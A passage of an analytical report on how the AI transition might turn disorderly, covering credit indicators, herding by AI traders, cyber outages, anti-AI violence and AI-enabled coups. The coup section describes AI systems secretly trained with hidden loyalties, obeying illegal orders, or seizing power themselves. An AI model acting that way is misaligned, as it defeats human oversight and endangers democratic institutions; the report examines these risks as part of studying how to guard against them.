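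| Private credit | Prices of business development companies had fallen, and funds were limiting withdrawals |

Apart from private credit, this evidence suggests that markets were orderly, but it ends a week before the worst day. The evidence for November is thinner. Lagarde's reassuring letter about hyperscalers' bonds dates from 6 November and mostly describes earlier sales. Ten days later, Barr was still discussing forced sales by hedge funds as a possibility.

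Share prices also suggest that margin calls were not driving the market. On 4 December, after another day of losses, the Nasdaq closed at 24,187 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens*, 2026), only half a percent below its close on 5 November. Margin calls would probably have kept prices falling for weeks, as each round of sales caused the next.

Markets had also coped with a smaller shock in the spring, when global shares fell by about 8 percent after the conflict in the Middle East escalated. The IMF called that adjustment "orderly", according to Business Today's *IMF flags rising global financial stability risks* (2026). These episodes are modestly reassuring, but a system that can handle a 12 percent fall might not handle a 50 percent fall, and the Nasdaq lost 78 percent after 2000.

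The calm in credit markets during the autumn's 12 percent fall is only weak evidence that the financial system is robust. Suppose credit markets would stay calm through such a fall 95 percent of the time if the system is robust, and 80 percent of the time if it is fragile. An observer who had put the probability of fragility at 30 percent should then lower it only to about 27 percent. Calm markets after a fall of 30 or 40 percent would be much stronger evidence of robustness.

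### Market indicators that separate the two paths

The path is orderly if investors charge only AI borrowers more, and disorderly if credit conditions also worsen for borrowers with no connection to AI. The most useful indicators compare these two groups.

| Indicator | On an orderly path | On a disorderly path | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit spreads (the extra yield on a company's bonds over government bonds) | Rise for AI borrowers only | Rise sharply for unrelated companies too | Below the long-run median in late October; slightly up for weaker borrowers |
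| Price of insurance against default | Rises gradually for the weakest AI companies | Jumps for many companies at once, including the banks and insurers that lent to them | 0.2 to 1.6 percent of the debt per year for hyperscalers in the IMF's April report |
| Failed bond sales | A few borrowers postpone and return within weeks at a higher yield | Sound companies cannot sell bonds for a month or more | More than $680 billion of AI-related debt sold by October |
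| Limits on fund withdrawals | Stay within private credit, and requests decline | Spread to funds that hold ordinary bonds | In force at some private credit funds, with money still leaving |
| Cancelled data centres | Developers drop plans before they borrow much | Builders abandon half-finished sites because lenders have pulled out | No official count |

An investor can turn a credit spread into a rough probability of default:

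*yearly probability of default = spread / (1 − share of the debt that lenders recover)*

If a company pays 3 percentage points more than the government to borrow, and lenders expect to recover 40 percent of their money after a default, this spread implies a 5 percent chance of default each year. The true probability is usually lower, because part of the spread rewards investors for taking the risk, on top of covering their expected losses. A sudden rise in the spread is therefore more informative than its level.

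The price of default insurance (credit default swaps, to traders) often reacts before bond prices do. At a price of 1.5 percent, insuring $10 million of debt costs $150,000 a year. But for some companies, so few people trade this insurance that a single bank protecting a large loan can push up the price. A rise for one company is therefore weak evidence of credit trouble unless its bonds also fall.

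A record month for bond sales could be a sign of fear, because companies that expect trouble may borrow early while they still can. It helps to look at which companies are selling. If Microsoft and Amazon can still borrow but smaller cloud companies have stopped selling bonds, lenders have already become more selective. A month in which no company with a weak credit rating, in any industry, sold a bond would be much more worrying.

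Withdrawal limits are hard to interpret as a sign of stress because they are meant to prevent forced sales. A fund that pays out 5 percent a quarter, as its rules allow, is working as planned even if investors want more. The amount investors ask to withdraw matters more than the limit. If requests fall from 8 percent one quarter to 6 percent the next, the pressure is easing, but if they climb to 15 percent, investors will get only a third of what they asked for and may start selling other assets.

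Project cancellations usually come last, and many have non-financial causes, such as too little grid power or objections from local voters. Cancellations before construction can make the transition more orderly by preventing a glut of data centres that would reduce the value of existing ones. It is therefore useful to count separately the sites where work stopped after lenders had paid for part of the building.

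## How AI trading and cyberattacks could start or speed up a crisis

Most financial crises have given lenders and officials at least a few days to find buyers, raise capital or calm depositors. AI could shorten that time. AI systems that manage money could all sell within minutes of each other. Criminals or hostile states could also use AI to attack banks, payment systems or the cloud companies that banks depend on. Customers who can't reach their money may then lose confidence in a sound bank.

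### Why AI traders might all sell at once

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, the economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann (2024) doubt that AI will create new basic causes of financial crises. They argue that it will amplify three old ones: high leverage, a rush into safe assets when firms fear for their survival, and a system so opaque that firms stop trusting each other. They write that financial firms try to make profits on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000, but on the remaining day they try to survive, and their actions then cause bank runs and forced sales.

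When prices drop, an AI system that manages a fund has the same basic choice as a person. It can run, by selling assets and calling in loans, or it can stay. Suppose staying through a crisis would cost the fund $50 million, while selling when there is no crisis would cost $5 million. If *p* is the probability of a crisis, the fund should run when

*p × 50 > (1 − p) × 5*

This is true whenever *p* is above about 9 percent, so selling can make sense even if a crisis is unlikely. Funds with similar models and data would reach that threshold at about the same time. Their sales would then make a crisis more likely and give everyone else a reason to sell. Since the first seller gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt, a fund with a fast system has good reason to sell before it is sure a crisis is coming. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that a crisis that once took days or weeks could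 unfold in minutes or hours.

AI may also be least reliable at such moments. A typical rich country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43, so a model has few examples to learn from. Firms don't announce how they would behave in the next crisis, and they probably don't know. An AI system could therefore model ordinary markets very well and still misjudge a panic.

Much simpler programs have already made sell-offs worse. On 19 October 1987, American shares fell by more than a fifth in one day, while programs meant to limit investors' losses sold more as prices fell. Danielsson and Uthemann blame the crash on this kind of trading, although other economists think it was only one of several causes.

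### The case that AI will calm markets

If an AI system estimates that a shock is minor, its best move is to buy while prices are low, which limits the fall. It could also check a false rumour about a company against its accounts in seconds, whereas a frightened person might just sell. If different firms' systems reach different conclusions, sellers can find buyers.

Danielsson and Uthemann accept much of this. They expect AI to smooth out everyday price swings but make rare crashes worse, a change that would be hard to detect in time. Suppose AI eliminated most small daily falls but doubled the yearly chance of a severe crash from 5 to 10 percent. Someone who watched the market for five years would have a 59 percent chance of seeing no severe crash, and might well decide that AI had made markets safer.

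### AI investors in a withdrawal game

In *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2025), Stanford research scientist Sophia Kazinnik describes an experiment she co-authored, which tested whether AI investors would rush to withdraw from a sound mutual fund. Each investor can withdraw early for a smaller but certain payoff, or stay and possibly earn more. Early withdrawals leave less for those who stay, as with the private loan fund in the previous section.

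A simple version, with invented numbers, shows why the choice is difficult. Anyone who withdraws early gets back $1. The fund's assets will be worth $1.10 per dollar invested if it can hold them to the end, but less if it has to sell them early. Those who stay receive

*payoff for staying = 1.10 × (1 − n/s) / (1 − n)*

where *n* is the share of investors who withdraw and *s* is the early sale price per dollar of assets.

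| Share who withdraw | Payoff for staying if assets sell for 90 cents | Payoff for staying if assets sell for 80 cents |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.10 | $1.10 |
| 20% | $1.07 | $1.03 |
| 40% | $1.02 | $0.92 |
| 60% | $0.92 | $0.69 |

Staying is the better choice if fewer than 45 percent withdraw in the first case, or fewer than 27 percent in the second. The investors would do best if they all stayed, but each has to guess what the others will do.

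The researchers replaced human investors with AI agents. Q-learning agents learn by trial and error over many rounds, while language-model agents read a description of the game and reason about what to do. The researchers varied how risky the payoffs were and how much the agents knew about the fund's true condition. They measured fragility by how many agents withdrew when the fund's condition didn't justify it.

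The Q-learning agents tended to withdraw too early, often together, and did worst when they were uncertain about the fund. In theory that uncertainty should have made no difference. Kazinnik says they can learn the wrong lesson if staying occasionally pays nothing. A basic learning rule shows how:

*new estimate = old estimate + α × (latest payoff − old estimate)*

Suppose staying pays $2.20 half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of $1.10. An agent that starts with the correct estimate and sets *α* at 0.2 will lower its estimate to $0.88 after one round that pays nothing. Withdrawing for $1 now looks better, and an agent that withdraws no longer sees what staying would have earned. It may not discover its mistake unless it sometimes stays anyway.

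The language-model agents stayed closer to what economic theory recommends. Their fragility rose smoothly as the fund's assets became harder to sell. But some withdrew while others in the same situation stayed invested. This counts against the assumption that AI investors will always move together, at least if they are based on language models.

The game is much simpler than a real market. It has a single fund, and Kazinnik left mixed groups of agents and connected funds for later research. The language models also received a written description of the game, whereas a fund manager in a panic has to rely on incomplete and contradictory news. Kazinnik notes that vague or conflicting information makes these agents' behaviour harder to predict. The experiment shows that the type of AI matters a great deal, but it can't show how often panics would occur at real funds.

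### Circuit breakers for AI agents

Speed is only one of the features of AI that could destabilise finance. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) is the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for its scientific committee, begin with five familiar sources of trouble:

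- funds and banks that promise cash faster than they can sell their assets
- many firms holding the same investments
- close links between firms
- services that no other supplier can replace
- leverage

They then rank eleven features of AI that could make these worse. The difficulty of monitoring AI systems comes first, followed by dependence on a few suppliers, the use of similar models, and too much trust in AI. Speed comes fifth, and the four features ranked above it would still be a problem if regulators slowed every trade down.

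Cecchetti and colleagues recommend stronger circuit breakers, which are rules that stop trading when prices move too far. They also suggest changing capital and liquidity requirements, labelling financial products that use AI, making AI providers bear some of the losses, and giving supervisors better technology and more staff. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has suggested market-wide circuit breakers for AI agents.

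American exchanges already stop share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day. Much shorter pauses can also work. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The recovery began soon after an automatic five-second pause in the main futures market, which gave buyers time to return.

A circuit breaker on one exchange might only move the selling to other markets. While trading in American shares is halted, AI agents could sell cryptocurrency, foreign shares or government bonds. Traders who expect a halt may also rush to sell before it begins. An extra 15 minutes is of little use to an AI system that has already decided to sell, so the pause mainly helps people, who can use it to correct false news, find buyers or switch off a faulty system. A circuit breaker for AI agents would probably have to cover several markets at once,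 and regulators would need to know which orders came from AI.

### How an outage could become a run

A cyberattack can start a financial crisis without anyone stealing money. The ECB says an attack can spread through interrupted operations, financial links and lost confidence, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026).

The simplest way a cyberattack can cause harm is by interrupting operations, so that employers can't pay wages and shops can't take cards. An outage at one bank can also spread to others, because banks use the payments they receive during the day to make their own. Suppose a bank starts the day with $2 billion in cash, expects to receive $10 billion and has to pay out $11 billion. If an outage at another bank holds up $4 billion of the incoming money, the first bank is $3 billion short. It has to borrow or delay its own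 payments, which leaves other banks short. In November 1985, a software fault stopped the Bank of New York from delivering government bonds to buyers while it still had to pay the sellers, and it borrowed more than $22 billion overnight from the Federal Reserve.

Customers' confidence is harder to predict. A customer who can't log in doesn't know whether the bank's computers or its finances have failed. Once service returns, the customer may move the money to be safe, and customers of other banks with the same technology supplier may move theirs before their own bank goes down. Withdrawals can be very fast. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to take out $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of its deposits. That bank had real losses, however, which a bank with only a computer failure would not. A bank facing withdrawals that large may have to sell assets at a loss.

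This sequence can stop early because customers with insured deposits have little reason to run, and most people will put up with an outage of a few hours if their balances are correct afterwards. A long outage, or one that corrupts the records of who owns what, would be much more dangerous.

Shared suppliers make simultaneous failures more likely. Suppose each of ten banks runs its own systems and has a 1 percent chance a year of a week-long outage. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same week is practically zero. If all ten move to one cloud company with the same 1 percent risk, each bank is as safe as before, but the chance that they all fail together rises to 1 percent. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike started an outage that caused about $5.4 billion in losses (Randall, 2026, *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses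 systemic risk to markets*).

### Bailey's letter and the ECB's evidence

In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors as chair of the Financial Stability Board. He warned that the most advanced AI might change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and so damage confidence across the financial system. Seers reported for Reuters that Bailey considered this the most immediate concern for global finance, and that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models.

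According to the FSB (2026), Bailey asked governments to support the safe release of AI models and asked financial firms to make sure they and their main suppliers could recover from an attack. His letter also warned about leverage in bond and share markets.

European officials had reached a similar view. In June the ESRB raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe", and in July it issued a formal warning about advanced AI models (ESRB, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system*, 2026). Only half a year earlier, Cecchetti and colleagues had put malicious use seventh among their eleven features.

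*Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn and colleagues, 2026), an ECB paper published on 16 November, focuses mainly on cost, according to EconoTimes. It argues that cheap AI agents make attacks easier to launch, while banks have to pay for the best models, follow rules on using them and make decisions more slowly. Anthropic released Mythos, a model with advanced cyber abilities, to a restricted group in April 2026. Four months later, Chinese models matched it on simpler security tests, though only the most advanced models could handle harder ones. Restricting access to a model may therefore give defenders a few months to prepare, at least against simpler attacks.

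No cyber incident has yet threatened the whole euro-area banking system, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). Deliberate attacks caused a fairly small share of major incidents between early 2025 and September 2026, and most major incidents did little damage. About one in five cyber incidents began at an outside supplier. But large suppliers can also protect banks, because they have staff and early access to AI models that small banks lack. Moving away from them could make each bank easier to attack, but also make it less likely that many banks fail at once.

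These figures cover a period when capable attack tools were mostly new or restricted, so they may understate the present danger. The ECB's separate database of attacks has used broader rules for counting incidents since February 2023, which may explain part of the recorded rise, but it also leaves out many ransomware attacks by criminals.

### The outages of November 2026

A series of failures in the United States soon showed how hard it can be to tell an attack from an accident. Disruptions occurred every weekday from Thursday 12 November to Tuesday 17 November, according to The Straits Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026).

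| What failed | Effect | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12 November | Outlook, Teams and Copilot went down | Not covered by the officials' detailed explanations |
| Air traffic control, 13 November | All US flights stopped for several hours | New fibre-optic cables flooded an older system with data |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Slow transactions and trouble with online accounts | A software bug |
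| United Airlines, 16 November | Delayed departures | An internal system outage |
| Apple, the same week | Several services went down | An internal update |

JPMorgan said its problem was "not cyber-related" and affected other banks only when they dealt with it (Bussewitz and Sweet, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*, 2026). Zelle, a payment network that several large banks own, kept running, but some users' payments were late. JPMorgan was processing transactions normally again by Monday evening and said that customers had kept access to their money throughout (EconoTimes, *JPMorgan Says Software Fault No Longer Delays Transactions*, 2026). By the criteria for an orderly transition, this was a brief failure of one bank's payments rather than of the payment system.

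Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that these were separate outages linked to maintenance and technical changes, and "not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack". ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that some experts considered this explanation plausible but others were unsatisfied. Vasant Dhar of New York University said that no one had "fully explained anything".

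AI may have contributed indirectly. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, relays a newspaper report that sources at banks and the National Security Agency blamed rushed security updates. AI models had reportedly been finding many weaknesses, and organisations tried to fix too many at once. This evidence is weaker than the headline suggests, because the explanation is second-hand, JPMorgan mentioned only a bug, and replacing old cables at an air traffic facility is not an emergency security update. But the general mechanism is credible, so AI could make outages more common even if no attack succeeds.

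### Indicators of a faster crisis

| Indicator | On an orderly path | On a disorderly path | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and spread of payment outages | A few hours at one bank | Days, or several large banks at once | Less than a day at JPMorgan, with delays for banks that dealt with it |
| Dependence on a few model or cloud suppliers | Banks can switch suppliers and have tested doing so | Most banks rely on the same few, with no substitute | Much of euro-area banks' technology outsourcing goes to a few non-EU companies |
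| Sudden price moves without news | Rare and confined to one market | More frequent, larger and in several markets at once | No official count |
| Time to restore service | Gets shorter, and records are intact | Gets longer, or banks have to rebuild records | Same day at JPMorgan |

Multiplying the hours an outage lasts by the share of payments it stops gives one score for its length and spread. An eight-hour failure scores 0.8 at a bank that handles 10 percent of payments and 4 at a supplier to banks that handle half of all payments. The actual difference is larger, because customers of the single bank can still use another one.

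Some measures of readiness are poor indicators of whether a country is on an orderly or disorderly path. ECB supervisors found weaknesses in technology or cyber security at 92 percent of banks, according to *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026). When nearly every bank has a weakness, the number that have practised restoring their systems from backups is a better indicator.

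The best available test of Danielsson and Uthemann's prediction is to track unexplained price moves alongside ordinary volatility. Smaller daily swings together with more frequent sudden jumps would fit their account well. If swings and jumps both declined for several years, including through a serious shock, the case that AI calms markets would be much stronger. An outsider can't currently tell whether a sudden fall began with similar models, a false headline or one large seller, so regulators could learn more by requiring firms to mark orders that AI agents place without human approval.

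## What could make the politics of the transition disorderly

Job losses, defaults and outages all lead to political disputes about who should pay for the damage and whether to slow AI down. These disputes can be fierce without making the transition disorderly, as long as people pursue them through elections, courts, strikes and peaceful protest. Politics becomes disorderly if many people turn to violence, if a small group uses AI to seize power, or if a government ignores a problem for years and then bypasses the courts and the legislature to deal with it.

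### How people react to economic loss

Banking crises tend to push voters towards the far right. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers 827 elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. From 1919 on, far-right parties averaged about 6 percent of the vote in the five years before a crisis and about 10 percent in the five years after it. The paper estimates the increase at about 30 percent after adjusting for economic growth and inflation, enough to take a party from 10 percent of the vote to 13. Far-left parties made no clear gains.

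Ordinary recessions had little or no effect on votes, and very deep recessions without a banking crisis had a much smaller effect than banking crises. An AI bust that brought down banks would therefore probably change politics more than a share-price crash like the one in 2000. The effect of mass job loss without a banking crisis is harder to judge, because nothing in the data closely resembles it.

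Governing also became harder after crises. Since 1950, governing parties' vote share has been 4.4 percentage points lower than usual in the five years after a crisis, and parliaments have had about one extra party. Protests, strikes and riots together more than doubled, from about 1.2 a year to just under 3. But the increase in riots came from the years between the world wars. Since 1950, protests and strikes have increased after crises, but Funke and colleagues found no measurable rise in riots. Most of the political effects faded within ten years.

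These averages are imprecise. In the simplest comparison over the whole period, the far right gained 4.9 points, but the margin of error includes gains from almost nothing to more than 9 points. Some classifications are also debatable, such as counting Italy's Five Star Movement as far left.

Unrest tends to increase when governments cut spending. Ponticelli and Voth (2020), in *Austerity and anarchy*, counted demonstrations, riots, general strikes, assassinations and attempted revolutions in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. Countries had fewer than 1.4 incidents a year when government spending was rising, 2.7 when it fell by more than 3 percent of GDP, and about 4 when it fell by 5 percent or more. Tax rises made little difference.

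Spending cuts also mattered more than the recession. For a country of 10 million people whose economy is shrinking by 2 percent, Ponticelli and Voth predict 0.1 incidents a year if the government cuts spending by 1 percent of GDP, and 1 incident a year if it cuts by 10 percent. If the economy shrinks by 10 percent but the cuts stay at 1 percent, they predict only 0.27 incidents a year.

Economic downturns can cause both spending cuts and protests, so the researchers also looked at cuts they could predict from neighbouring countries' earlier budgets, and found the same pattern. It appeared only in democracies, perhaps because protest is safer there. Most of the extra incidents were demonstrations, strikes and riots, with few assassinations or coups. The counts come from *New York Times* articles, which probably missed many small events. If AI reduces revenue from taxes on pay, these results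 suggest that a government would face less unrest by raising other taxes than by cutting spending.

### Threshing machines and robots

Workers have sometimes attacked the machines that replaced them. In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began the Swing riots, the largest wave of unrest in English history. Threshing grain by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive. More than 3,000 riots followed in 45 counties. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. The army eventually put down the unrest, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

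Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched old newspapers and farm surveys for threshing machines in 9,674 parishes. Swing riots broke out in 26.1 percent of the parishes with known machines and 13.6 percent of the others. To test whether the machines were a cause, they compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were worth buying only for wheat, which grew badly on heavy English clay. Parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines and fewer riots, although unrest had been no less common there before 1830.

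By this method, each extra machine led to more than six extra riots. That number is too large to take literally, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots. It is this large partly because most machines don't appear in the records. Newspapers had advertised machines in only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters are known to have attacked one, so each recorded machine probably stands for several.

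The link between machines and riots was a third as strong in parishes close to manufacturing towns, where labourers could find other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. Both comparisons are simple correlations, but they fit the idea that when displaced workers find new jobs, there is less violence as well as less hardship.

Threshing machines had been spreading quickly since about 1810, but the great wave of riots came twenty years later, after a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. AI could likewise displace workers for years before an unrelated shock sets off serious unrest, so a quiet period would not be strong evidence that the transition will stay orderly.

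Modern automation has affected how people vote more than it has caused riots. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) examined voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. People whose background made them more likely to work in jobs that robots could do were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers adjusted for their views on immigration and tradition.

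*Political Machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016, and with them the presidency, if American firms had not installed more robots in the preceding years. Donald Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so a small effect from robots, or from many other factors, could have changed the result.

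Technology can also help the party in power. *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar* (Gallego, Kurer and Schöll, 2022) followed British workers from 1997 to 2017. Computers raised the pay of people with medium or high education, who then became more likely to vote. They also became more likely to support the Conservatives and, in a separate comparison, whichever party was in power. AI may have the opposite effect, because it threatens many of the same people. They tend to vote, write to newspapers and know lawyers, so they are well placed to be heard through lawful politics.

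### Violence and sabotage linked to AI

A few people have already used violence against AI companies and those who support them. The table lists some of the main incidents.

| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Meudon, France | Anarchists set fire to the construction site of an AI campus at a data centre |
| January 2026 | Berlin | An attack on power cables cut off 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses; the anarchist network that claimed it cited AI's use of electricity |
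| 6 April 2026 | Indianapolis | Someone fired 13 shots into the home of a city councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers" |
| 7 April 2026 | Pisa, Italy | Anarchists used incendiary devices at the building site of a university technology centre |
| 10 April 2026 | San Francisco | A man allegedly threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and then threatened its headquarters |
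| November 2026 | Amsterdam | Protesters forced their way onto a Microsoft building site, and police arrested 150 to 200 people |

Most of these cases come from *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026). Lubrano sees no coordinated campaign behind them, but lone attackers and small cells with different beliefs have chosen similar targets. Anarchists oppose surveillance and weapons, for example, while the man accused of attacking Altman's home had written that AI would probably cause human extinction. Two days after that attack, two people allegedly fired at the house from a car, but Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether they were targeting Altman.

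Nobody knows whether such violence is increasing, because no database tracks it comprehensively. Lubrano points out that existing databases often classify these attacks as "left-wing" or "environmentalist" violence. News reports also blur the difference between violence and ordinary protest. *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far* (Morales, 2026) reported in August that most of the people arrested at data-centre protests had acted peacefully and broken only "petty rules". But in September, protesters ransacked an AI lab and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres (Wilkins, 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*).

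Isolated attacks are weak evidence of a disorderly transition, because a few would probably occur even in an orderly one. How other people respond to them is more informative. GNET (2026), a research network that studies extremism online, found sympathy for the man who attacked Altman's home, including a comment that the attack "should be a nightly occurrence". In May, The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) linked some of the most threatening language to local decisions about new data centres.

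*Beyond Misuse* (2026), an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, offers a theory of why officials and executives become targets of violence. When an algorithm denies someone a benefit or software replaces a worker, often no single person made the decision. People who want someone to blame may then attack whoever is visible, such as a chief executive or a councillor who voted for a data centre. The article also warns about insiders, including displaced employees and AI researchers who have come to think their work is wrong. It doesn't estimate how often such violence will happen.

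According to *Beyond Misuse*, the danger grows when people suffer a real harm and believe that lawful ways of stopping it are closed. How local governments respond is therefore important. Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects* reported that more than 500 towns had restricted construction, which shows that opponents can win. But some councils had stopped hearing public comments. That may protect councillors from threats for a while, but it takes away one of the few lawful outlets for angry people. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described threats to officials and arrests of residents at public meetings.

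Heavy-handed policing could make this worse. Lubrano warns that treating every critic of technology as an extremist would confirm what violent groups say about surveillance and control. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported in September that one of the leading AI companies was preparing to monitor its opponents. Companies do need to protect their staff, but monitoring peaceful campaigners would probably damage trust in them more than it improved safety. Amsterdam's police set a better example at a protest over a Microsoft data center. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*, they first confiscated break-in tools and let the demonstrators go on to protest, and made arrests only after some of them forced their way in.

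### A struggle over who controls powerful AI

So far, anyone trying to seize power by force has needed many other people to cooperate. In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and rebel troops occupied government offices in Berlin. Civil servants ignored their orders, workers held a general strike, and the coup collapsed within a week. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed after three days.

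Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a plotter no longer has to persuade people to do it. The report describes three dangers:

- A head of state or company could deploy AI systems that obey that person even when the orders are illegal.
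- Someone could secretly train AI systems to be loyal to them, and the army or government might then adopt those systems without noticing.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

The fewer people a coup needs, the less likely it is that any of them will refuse. Suppose a plot needs ten officials, and each has a 20 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten cooperate is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. If AI can replace eight of them, the chance that the other two cooperate is 64 percent. In practice, officials watch each other, so refusals tend to spread, and obedience also tends to spread once people think a coup will succeed. AI could therefore also help a plotter by making success look inevitable.

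Wealthy democracies have rarely fallen to coups. *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy collapsed with an income per person above Argentina's in 1975. This is good evidence about the past, but the pattern may depend on governments in rich countries needing their citizens' work and taxes, which is one reason they have to keep those citizens content. AI could reduce that need.

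Competition between AI developers is another safeguard. If several companies and countries have similar systems, a plotter would face equally well-equipped opponents. Chinese models matched Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on simpler security tests within four months, so exclusive access may not last long. Davidson and colleagues worry that AI could speed up AI research and turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one. A central disagreement is therefore how quickly rivals catch up with the best unreleased models, which outsiders can't observe directly.

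Using force also still requires people in most places. Armies have few robots that could occupy a city, and a data centre needs electricity, cooling and repairs that workers could refuse to provide. This dependence on people will weaken as armies automate. The US Defense Department plans to bring its drone programmes together under an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it aims to have working by October 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). A single command is normal in a military, but it also reduces the number of people who would have to go along with an illegal order.

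A plotter would also have to trust the AI. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant pointed out that a person who uses AI to take power can't easily use other people to keep the AI under control. A system with its own goals could then take power for itself. This risk should deter a careful plotter, but it makes an attempt by a reckless one even more dangerous.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, have outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most powerful systems. These measures would be useful even if a coup is very unlikely, since they also protect against spies and ordinary abuse of office. Their report argues persuasively that a coup is possible but gives little basis for estimating how likely it is.

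### Governments against companies and each other

A government may decide that a private company shouldn't control a technology with great military value, and the company may refuse to hand it over. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department declared the company a supply chain risk, a security label normally meant for suppliers with ties to hostile countries, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. The lawsuit was a sign of order, but it was more worrying that the government had used such a label to penalize an American company in a contract dispute.

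Even a government seizure of private companies can end lawfully. In April 1952 President Harry Truman ordered the government to take over most American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In June the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do this, and Truman returned the mills the same day. The workers then went on strike for about seven weeks. The seizure was a good reason to worry in April, but Truman's obedience in June was much stronger evidence about the state of American law.

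Rivalry between countries is more dangerous because no court can settle it. Suppose a government thinks it has a 50 percent chance of winning a conflict today, and that it would lose the equivalent of 30 percent of what is at stake by fighting. Attacking is then worth 20 percent. If it expects to get only 10 percent once its rival has much better AI, attacking now looks better than waiting. James Fearon described this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A country that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. The calculation changes if the country falling behind expects to catch up, or if nuclear weapons make fighting far too destructive. A government could also attack through sabotage or hacking, where it would lose less than in a war and could more easily deny responsibility.

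So far the rivalry has mostly taken the form of trade rules and diplomacy. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). In November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons, but left open whether the rules would be binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Both steps are lawful, but the experts drafting the weapons rules have two years to do it, and military AI could change a lot in that time.

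### Governments that react too late

Whether conflict stays within the law depends partly on state capacity, meaning a government's ability to pass laws, collect taxes, decide cases and deliver services. Suppose a country's courts can decide 10,000 employment and debt cases a week and normally receive 8,000. AI then causes so many layoffs and defaults that they receive 15,000 a week for half a year. By the end, 130,000 cases are waiting, and a new one takes 13 weeks to reach a judge. Once new cases return to their normal level, the courts need another 65 weeks to clear the backlog. A six-month surge can therefore keep courts backlogged for well over a year, and some of the people waiting will look for a remedy outside the courts.

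Public trust in elections and courts matters because courts and legislatures can't force everyone to obey, and it matters most when the stakes are highest. Adam Przeworski argued in *Democracy and the Market* (1991) that people accept losing an election largely because they may win a later one. A group that thinks it has a 40 percent chance of winning next time has a good reason to wait. If it believes that whoever controls AI will stay in power for good, it loses that reason and could be tempted to reject the result, just as a weakening country can be tempted to attack before it gets weaker.

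Abrams (2026) notes in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* that many people in Indianapolis spoke out against the data centre but only one turned to violence. The others evidently still thought it was worth arguing with their councillor, or at least that violence was wrong.

Slow governments can also break the law themselves, because ministers who have no plan when a crisis comes may take whatever powers let them act fastest. Germany's emergency decrees of the early 1930s were lawful at first, because the constitution let the president issue them when public order was in danger. In 1930 parliament passed 98 laws and the president issued 5 decrees. By 1932 there were 5 laws and 66 decrees.

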